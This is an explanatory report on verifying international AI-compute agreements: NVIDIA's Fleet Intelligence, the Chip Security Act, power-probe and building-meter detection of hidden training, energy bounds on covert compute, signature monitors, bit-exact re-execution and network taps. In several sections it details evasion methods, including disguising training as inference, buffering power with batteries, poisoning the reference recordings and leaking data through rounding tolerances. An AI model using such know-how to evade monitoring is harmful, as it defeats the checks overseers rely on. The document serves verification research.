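According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer enrols each machine and chooses how long the service keeps the data (365 days by default). The agent can't change a GPU's settings, so it can't slow or stop a workload. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code and says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

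The service's firmware check runs daily or on request. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA compares them with the values it recorded when it built the firmware. NVIDIA mentions signatures only for these measurements, so the trustworthiness of the power and utilisation readings still depends on whoever controls the machine that sends them.

These readings overlap with the ones Rahman and Tajdari used, so a similar classifier might find hidden training on enrolled machines, but not banned models that are already trained. NVIDIA's stated purposes are maintenance and, more recently, preventing smuggling.

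Until November 2026 the service was optional for everyone. Tom's Hardware then reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The announcement doesn't cover US cloud companies, and NVIDIA gave no start date.

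Neoclouds have to show where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tracking system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges their location partly from communication delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the request must have come from within about 100 km. If the reply really comes from the chip being checked, an operator can delay it to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the chip seem closer.

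Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require checks on exported chips. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after reports that smugglers were taking restricted AI chips to China. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require chipmakers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them.

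The Act's checks cover only a chip's location, so a GPU in an approved data centre in Malaysia could run a banned model and still pass all of them. Rahman and Tajdari argue that location checks in general are insufficient unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to new technology on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but regular audits of the buyer's premises would count as one. Other options include statements from the companies and a signal that the GPU sends when it comes online. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text doesn't require inspections to be random, so an operator could move chips before the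 inspectors arrived.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. The rule applies to chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. As worded, it would exempt a chip already installed abroad until the chip changed hands or moved to another country, and it would never cover chips that stayed in the United States.

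One provision that could help enforce a ban on AI models would require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, and when there is evidence of tampering. A regulator that later wanted to monitor workloads would need similar reports and a reliable list of chips and their owners. The committee's text allows the department to keep such a list but doesn't require it.

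In July 2026 supporters moved to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. Faisal writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release the text within days. The Act was not yet law as of 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the chip measures under consideration up to a 65% chance of passing.

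The chip industry has opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology trade groups have argued that companies should first validate the method on a global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that nobody can test the method on that scale without deploying it, and that working prototypes already exist on the H100. The prototypes weaken the claim that tracking is infeasible, but they don't show how often it would fail across millions of chips.

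Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed computer chips, says NVIDIA is more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this. Foster's account is second-hand, but it became more believable three weeks later, when NVIDIA decided to require location checks at foreign neoclouds.

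In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned rules to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. This would be the first of these measures to control whether a chip works at all, but a licensed operator could still run any model on it.

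## Measuring power from outside the machine

Every check in a driver or chip depends on hardware that the operator holds, but a sensor on the power cable can belong to the verifier. A GPU draws current whenever it does arithmetic. The sensor's readings never pass through the chip's counters or the operator's software, so the operator can't invent them or replay old ones. To change the readings, the operator has to change what the chip does, tamper with the sensor, or bring in power by another route.

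Measuring power outside the machine also works with confidential computing, which blocks memory searches, and with pass-through, since the cloud company still owns the power cable. It is most useful to an outside inspector, who can't trust the operator's software.

Power measurements can help a verifier work out what kind of computing a chip is doing, and how much. Studies from autumn 2026 had fairly encouraging results for identifying the kind of computing, at least when the prohibited work is training, but much less encouraging results for estimating the amount. None of them tested whether a verifier could detect a banned model running inference.

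### What the verifier has to install

Measuring power precisely takes a lot of equipment, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains. A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but the total includes cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors, whose power use the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids the error in that estimate, but may mean redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

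One sensor per chip would also mean making and installing millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would need far fewer devices, but their measurements would have larger errors. Either option should still be much cheaper than replacing existing chips with ones that have better built-in security, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

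The verifier then has to stop anyone from tampering with the sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures, which show damage if someone opens them, and routine inspections of a random sample. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They could compare the meter readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many data centres already have cameras that could help, but that inspections can only be so thorough. It also describes a stronger kind of enclosure, which derives an encryption key from physical measurements of itself. Opening the enclosure changes those measurements, so the key no longer works and the data inside stays encrypted.

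Honest operators also have reason to distrust the sensors, because a foreign government could use them for spying or sabotage. A GPU's emissions can reveal a model's architecture, and *Kraken* (2026) describes an attack meant to extract LoRA weights as well, using radio waves picked up at a distance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all parties use the same simple, open-source design. The operator could keep the devices off the internet, scan them, and take a random sample apart. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the owner's staff watched, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

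Gargiulo and Kulp expect a probe on each chip to require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Such probes suit a treaty that already stations inspectors in large data centres better than a national law that covers every business with a few GPUs.

The simplest use of a meter is to look for hidden chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this power accounting. The verifier works out how much power the declared chips should draw and compares it with the actual draw. A thousand undeclared GPUs at 400 watts each would add 400 kilowatts, which an inspector should notice in a small facility but might miss in one that draws 100 megawatts. The comparison can't show what the chips are doing.

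### Recognising training from a chip's current

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that clips around a cable and responds to the changing magnetic field of the current inside. They attached it to the cables supplying one NVIDIA H200 and took about 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of ordinary work. They ran 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, through inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning that processes several batches of text before each update. They recorded each combination of model and task ten times. The remaining 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the chip idle.

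The classifier has the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry detector. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal is distributed across frequencies, and none depends on the signal's overall strength. The classifier correctly labeled 97% of recordings as training, inference or other work when tested on models that were not in its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

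The verifier may not need such fast readings. Almost all the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. At two bytes per reading, that cuts the data from about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day to less than 7 gigabytes, which would make it easier for an inspectorate to monitor thousands of chips.

They then made 680 recordings of an operator trying to make training look like inference, using four disguises on all 17 models.

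| General type of disguise | Detection by a detector that has seen no disguises | Detection after retraining on the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
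| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models. The speed losses come from four models and are relative to full fine-tuning. A 69% loss means training on the same text takes more than three times as long.

LoRA mixed with inference was hardest to detect because the weight update took up only about 1% of each five-second recording, too little to shift features calculated over the whole recording. The added rule checks for the update itself, which appears as a brief, deep dip in the current, mostly at low frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it added a few when they calibrated it on some recordings and tested it on others.

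The current probe did better against disguised LoRA than Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry detector, whose worst result was 43%, probably because an update that lasts a fraction of a second doesn't show up in readings taken once a second. But that 43% came from a disguise designed to beat the detector, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp did not test an operator who knew about the added rule. The probe's 98% may therefore be too optimistic for such an operator.

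Their inference recordings also contain only prefill, the phase most like training, and no decode, the phase in which a model writes its answer. Using only prefill made inference harder to tell apart from training, but the 97% figure doesn't show how the classifier would label a chatbot that spends most of its time in decode.

Kimpson later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200 running a much smaller model. The classifier trained without disguises missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the chip. The one trained with disguises caught that run but also labeled all the permitted prefill as training. A verifier therefore can't trust a published classifier at a new site. Kimpson's own signature check uses the same type of probe, but its recordings come from the chip it will monitor.

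The probe misses any current that the GPU draws through its slot in the server, as Kimpson notes. It also responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure the total energy a chip uses.

### One meter for a whole building

Attaching a probe to every GPU would be a huge job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter on the electricity supply to a rack or building. They had no measurements from such a meter and used simulated data to test their method of detecting hidden training.

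During a large training run, all the chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. An inference service has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The beat varies slightly because one overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours, so a test for a fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues divided each five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces, measured the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searched for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Sonar operators and astronomers use the same technique to follow faint signals that drift in frequency.

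This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-positive rate of 1% per five-minute window. The best fixed-frequency test's detection rate fell from 98% to 23% when the frequency of the power swings drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32% because most of the rise and fall in power cancels out. A verifier would therefore need to check how quickly a building's existing meters respond before relying on them.

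Only one of eight disguises, making large variations in the amount of work per training step, hid much from the method. At best, it concealed 73% of five-minute windows. A full day of monitoring still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with false alarms at about one in a thousand permitted facilities. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a small experiment, a model with 30 million weights needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

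These figures apply to a building where training has largely replaced the declared inference. In the main simulation, the hidden run uses 90% of the AI computing power. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced that share, they gave the rest to smaller training jobs. They did not test a small hidden run in a building otherwise full of inference, which would probably be much harder to detect.

Batteries between the chips and the meter could also hide the pattern by supplying power during each burst and recharging between bursts, which would leave a flat reading. An operator might install them for legitimate reasons, because large training runs can disturb the electricity grid. The verifier could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would charge and discharge in time with the bursts. If the batteries are inside the racks, the second meter has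 to go there too.

Power use also rises and falls regularly during some permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of servers that do only prefill and large batches of test questions. Permitted fine-tuning would also trigger the detector. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow small training runs but ban large ones, so the verifier would still need to know how much computing had taken place.

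### How much computing a meter can miss

It seems natural to work out the amount of computing from the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much an operator could hide from a verifier who did this. They begin with a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a machine uses for anything other than computation, such as idle power and cooling. A verifier could calculate the number of operations per second by subtracting the overhead from the measured power and dividing by the energy per operation. This only works if the overhead is known and the energy per operation is fixed, and the operator controls both.

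In tests on an NVIDIA A100, changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the numbers themselves altered it by a factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Overall, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The same total energy could therefore reflect a few energy-intensive operations or many efficient ones. Baker and colleagues had already warned that a power reading might yield only a "menu of options", with different operation counts for training and inference.

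Suppose an operator does all the declared work and some hidden work as well. Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter readings can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same time in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means that up to a tenth of the chip's capacity could be going to hidden work.

Energy sets one limit on β. To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain, including the highest plausible energy per operation and the highest plausible overhead. An operator who keeps both low can spend the difference on hidden work. Capacity sets the other limit, because the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In symbols:

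Energy limit: β ≤ (*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + *w* ÷ *F*) ÷ *c*

Capacity limit: β ≤ (1 − *h*) × *g*

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. The range of possible overhead power is *w*, and *F* is the chip's top speed in the declared format. The lowest energy per hidden operation is *c*, and *g* is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one.

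The smaller limit applies. More declared work makes it easier to hide extra energy use in the total but leaves less free time, so the energy limit rises with *h* while the capacity limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is the value of *h* at which the two limits are equal.

In one second, an A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations or twice as many 8-bit ones. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, the limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations. At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules each, these operations could use from 144 to 287 joules, a range of 143 joules. The overhead could be from about 60 to 101 watts, which adds another 41 joules of uncertainty over the second.

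The operator can therefore use 184 joules unnoticed. The most efficient 8-bit operation uses 0.51 picojoules, so this is enough energy for about 361 trillion hidden operations. The free 58% of the second is enough time for about the same number. Dividing 361 by 312 gives a β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden operations are in the faster format.

That is an upper limit, and an operator may not be able to reach it, since it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built an actual example. They compared an honest run with one that did the same declared work using less energy and added hidden 8-bit work. The energy totals were close enough that the verifier would have accepted the second run, which hid computing equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for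 this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Both figures would mean a serious gap in a treaty, but they exaggerate how much useful work an operator could hide. The 0.51-picojoule operations multiply zeros, which does no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a real layer of a language model in 8-bit numbers on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. Substituting that value into the worked case, with everything else unchanged, reduces β from 1.16 to about 0.40. If the hidden work is training in 16-bit numbers, which they consider much more likely than 8-bit training, their upper limit is 0.66.

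The verifier can lower β further with more information or stronger assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| Added condition | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the power draw and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost, and knows the original chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layer tested | 0.071 |
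| The chip is warm and loaded throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

The second row is the hardest to achieve. Voltage rises with clock speed, and energy per operation rises with voltage, so a re-run at the wrong clock speed gives the wrong energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can yet observe the clock reliably, though an antenna beside the rack might one day do so. Without a reliable clock reading, β stays at about 1 even if the verifier re-runs everything. They also had to assume that the energy per operation measured on the verifier's machine would be within 0.05 picojoules of the operator's. They found that chips of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but did not test different models or cooling systems.

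The 0.059 figure is a best case under laboratory conditions. Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, which is acceptable in an experiment where nobody is cheating. An outside meter would also pick up power-supply losses and changes in cooling, which would probably raise β. They have not extended the calculation to many chips, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work.

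### Why the two results are compatible

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognises training 97% of the time from the pattern of changes in the power supply's current, regardless of the current's overall strength. This is compatible with the bound that a meter can miss 40% of a chip's capacity, because that bound is based on total energy and ignores the pattern.

For example, the probe might correctly label every window on a chip as inference without showing whether the chip did 100 trillion or 200 trillion operations in a second. An energy total might not rule out a large hidden computation that a brief dip in the current would show to be training. A verifier looking for hidden training should therefore check both total energy and patterns in the current. Nobody has yet tested whether an operator can satisfy an energy check and fool a pattern classifier at the same time, which would be harder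 than doing either alone.

### A banned model among permitted ones

This combination helps much less when the hidden work is also inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would ideally give inference the same label whether the model is banned or permitted. They tested it on unfamiliar models to show that its output doesn't depend on which model is running.

Their published recordings show 17 named models doing inference on the same chip, so someone could also use them to train a classifier to tell those models apart. Other researchers have identified architectures in a similar way from radio waves and telemetry. The classifier would have the same problem with fine-tuned copies.

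The energy bound is more useful if the operator runs the banned model in addition to the declared work. But even the strictest β of 0.059 leaves about 18 trillion operations per second unexplained on an A100. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so this could process more than 1,000 tokens a second, or several dozen conversations at once.

That estimate is probably too high for decode, the stage when a model writes its answer. The language-model layer in the tests did a lot of arithmetic for each read from memory. Decode for a few users does much less, so each operation uses more energy and the spare energy produces fewer tokens. But the declared work's energy use is also harder to predict during decode, so the operator can hide more undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues measured neither effect.

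The bound is much less useful if the operator runs the banned model instead of the declared one. It assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. A banned model of the same size and shape would use no extra energy. In the worked case, the verifier has to allow for a twofold range in energy per operation, so even a larger model that needs nearly twice as much computing could in principle stay within the accepted total.

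External power meters are most useful against banned inference when the rules allow little or no computing. The A100 in these tests drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, while a fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts. If an agreement requires a chip to be switched off or idle, a meter will quickly reveal sustained use, whichever model is running. If the agreement allows the chip to run some models but not others, the verifier also needs evidence that the declared model produced the declared outputs.

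## Verifying that only declared models run

With power meters and most of the other detectors described so far, the verifier looks for prohibited work and so has to know what that work looks like. An agreement can instead require the operator to declare every model and every other job that its chips will run. The verifier then looks for departures from the declaration and needs no catalogue of banned models, because running any undeclared model breaks the rule, even one the verifier has never heard of.

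The verifier can check a declaration by comparing the chips' behaviour with a recording of permitted work, or by rerunning some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

### A signature of permitted work

In November 2026 Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of a signature check based on a GPU's supply current. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one NVIDIA H200. The only AI model recorded has 168 million weights, about 1/400 as many as Llama 3.3.

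The software cuts the recordings into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, none of which depends on the current's overall strength. It builds 500 decision trees from windows of declared activity (idle, prefill and decode). Each tree splits the windows at random until it has separated them from one another. An unusual window usually ends up alone after a few splits, so fewer splits give a higher score. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows from separate idle and decode recordings exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive windows score above the threshold.

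The detector learned only from declared work, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of windows from each of five kinds of disguised training. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same chip also caught them all. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, which makes those cases weaker evidence. The disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include LoRA mixed with inference, which was the hardest to detect in earlier studies.

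The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. But this estimate comes from a single event. If false alarms occur independently, the result is compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 an hour.

The false-alarm rate during inference is even less certain, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the false alarm occurred. The monitor watched declared inference for less than half an hour and raised no alarms, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour for each GPU. To show that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours, a verifier would need about 3,000 hours of inference without an alarm. Even then, 10,000 GPUs could produce up to ten false alarms an hour.

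An alarm means only that the chip's activity didn't match its declaration. Undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are correct if the operator has to declare everything, but they don't help a regulator who is interested only in banned models. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

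### When the reference recording is wrong

The verifier has to build its reference by recording permitted work on the operator's own chips, where an accidental omission or deliberate tampering can spoil it. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which set off alarms during declared work, from silent failures, which let hidden training go undetected.

When the reference left out idle and prefill entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so a verifier would soon see that something was wrong.

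The failure became silent when Kimpson put idle periods back into the recordings used to set the threshold, but not into those used to train the detector. The detector scored idle periods as unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms during declared work, so to the verifier it would have looked like a working monitor at an honest operator's site.

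An operator could cause the same failure by training a model while the inspectors make the reference. When training made up about 5% of the windows that set the threshold, detection of the hardest disguised run fell from 100% to zero.

The verifier can test a monitor by running some known training. This test would expose the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. The test would not expose the tampering, because the tampered monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that is about as hard to detect as what the operator might hide. Inspectors also need to control the reference recordings and repeat them on several days. With references made from a few minutes of inference, the monitor flagged 29% of inference from other days, compared with 11% of the rest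 of the same run.

### Whether a signature can identify a model

Enforcing a ban on running certain models depends on how specific the signature is. In Kimpson's tests, windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of training or non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the start of each decode run, but at least one hidden run scored close to the threshold.

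When the reference lacked prefill, the check flagged all of the prefill, even though the same model was running. The check therefore responds to how a model uses the chip, so it might also flag a different model if its size or shape were very different.

Kimpson recorded only one model, so there is no detection rate for telling one model's inference from another's. The rate could well be low, because a study chose most of the 25 numbers to separate training from inference regardless of which model was running. Each model and load that a commercial service added to the reference would also widen the range of behaviour that the detector accepts. A fine-tuned copy would be hardest to notice. The signature check is a promising way to find hidden training, but it has not yet been shown to find a banned model.

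### Running the work again

Re-execution tests the model's results directly. The operator logs each input, its output and the model that supposedly produced that output, and immediately gives the verifier a hash of the record. The hash reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the operator from changing them later. The verifier then picks records at random, and the operator supplies the originals. A computer that the verifier trusts runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares the results.

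Some companies may already be running models that differ from the ones they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services tested, all offering Meta's Llama models, deviated from the reference weights. A faulty setup can also cause such differences, so they may not be deliberate.

The verifier needs surprisingly few samples. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among *n* samples is:

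1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. These odds hardly depend on the size of the service, so a company that handles billions of requests needs no more checks than one that handles a million.

Verification is difficult because an honest operator may not get the same answer twice. In an experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable next token. These differences come from rounding, which a verifier can either reproduce or allow for.

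### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation comes from the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which is determined by the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in a batch rather than by chance. When these were fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were certain programs for compressed models, in which parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

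For an exact check, the operator has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the form in which they run
- how the model is divided among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and it adds just one number per pass. To check how the operator chose each token, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

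The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of several types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on an attention block of a model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate results matched those from the GPU. The operator can store just a hash of one result from late in the calculation, because that result depends on almost everything before it.

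The computing needed looks manageable for a large company. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Auditing 3,200 of its requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records. The audit would take about three server processors running at ordinary speed, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate a GPU's rounding. An audit of 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would need at least 2,750 processors.

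Exact matching should expose almost any change to the weights. Even a lightly fine-tuned copy fails as clearly as an unrelated model. No method based on power or architecture can do this. The comparison can also reveal unlogged requests that the operator processed in the same batch as declared ones, because batch size affects rounding. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting prefill on inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek has published software that makes results independent of batch size.

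So far the imitation program covers only dense models on NVIDIA chips, and it doesn't cover training. But mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya reran them on the same hardware, so an audit on matching GPUs could include them.

A mismatch is strong evidence that a record is wrong, but not that the operator cheated. A memory error or an incorrect software version in the log would also cause a mismatch. Cankaya's system overview therefore calls for the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a violator could blame a malfunction, or a harmless fault could cause a treaty to collapse.

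### Allowing for small differences

The verifier can instead accept small differences and look for larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues had the operator and verifier use the same random seed, which makes each token almost predictable. More than 98% of tokens then matched on an honest run. When a token didn't match, they measured how strongly the verifier's copy of the model preferred a different one, and averaged this over many tokens.

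In a second version, the operator also saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprint provides much more information per token because it can differ even when the chosen token is the same.

Karvonen and colleagues tested both versions on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They measured how well each check distinguished honest runs from altered ones at false-positive rates of up to 1%.

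| Change to the declared setup | Tokens needed, from the text alone | Tokens needed, with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | About 300 | 2–4 |
| Saved context stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 1,000–5,000 | About 4, or up to 20 for the noisiest model |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | A few thousand; unreliable for one model when the two parties' hardware differed | Can't detect it |

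Other research supports the general approach. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared a model's internal calculations on an Apple processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. Compressing the weights caused much larger differences than changing the hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a calculation departs from an idealised, full-precision version to distinguish ordinary rounding from a substituted or heavily compressed model.

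Karvonen and colleagues did not test replacing a model with a fine-tuned copy. Substantial fine-tuning should be as easy to detect as compression. A copy fine-tuned for one narrow task is harder to detect, but the verifier samples real requests, which would include that task if people were using the copy for it.

A fingerprint also shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model generated it. The verifier needs to check the choice of tokens as well, because otherwise an operator could submit another model's output with a valid fingerprint.

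Tolerance also brings back false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an audit of 3,000 samples from an honest operator would flag about 30. The verifier could recheck those with more text, but would have to consider that a lasting difference in the operator's hardware or software could be an innocent cause.

Both kinds of re-execution require the declared weights. Verifiers can easily get these for published models, but companies guard their private ones. Cankaya proposes an isolated audit room inside the operator's data centre with at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result would leave the room unless the computers agreed on it.

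### A second model off the record

Sampling logged requests can find false records but not missing ones. An operator could truthfully log every request to a permitted model, run a banned model on other chips without logging it, and pass every check, however many samples the verifier takes.

Network taps are meant to reveal omissions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every data cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal to confirm that the device sends nothing else. If the verifier later asks about some of the traffic, the operator must produce data that matches the hashes and show which declared work it belongs to.

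The device would also overwrite unused parts of each data packet and even out the timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. Nobody has built it, though its main components exist. It would work only if guards and inspections ruled out every other communication route, including radio signals and signals sent along power cables.

Cankaya and colleagues say that taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but don't directly prevent the work itself. Even blocking the results is difficult when re-execution tolerates small differences, because an operator can hide information in them. They estimate a limit of about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs at full output could then leak up to 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

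This leak matters even more for a ban on running models, because answers are far smaller than weights. A 300-token answer is about 5,000 bits, so the same channel could carry thousands of answers a second. Exact re-execution could nearly close that channel. One channel that would remain, faking hardware failures, could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day, or one such answer every five days.

The verifier can also combine power meters with re-execution to look for the spare capacity that a hidden model would need. Cankaya also suggests periodically filling all of a machine's memory with random data to erase anything hidden there. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks. To run a banned model afterwards, the operator would have to load it again through the taps and explain a 140 GB transfer.

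### Attesting that an approved model is loaded

With attestation, the hardware would report which model it had loaded. GPUs already produce signed reports on their firmware. For these reports to cover models as well, a trusted program would have to hash the weights as it loaded them, include the hash in the report and prevent later changes to the weights. The verifier would then compare the hash with a whitelist, without reading the memory.

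The hash has to describe the weights that actually run, which often differ from the ones the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains that even honest compression of the same model on different computers can give slightly different files, so an exact hash would reject some permitted copies. The paper tests a statistical comparison that raised no alarm on a published conversion held back for testing and caught every model in which tampering had changed at least 0.2% of the weights. Smaller changes might pass, and in one model tested, 0.2% of the compressed weights is about 2.2 million. Approving particular compressed files and rejecting all others would be simpler for the regulator, but users would have fewer to choose from.

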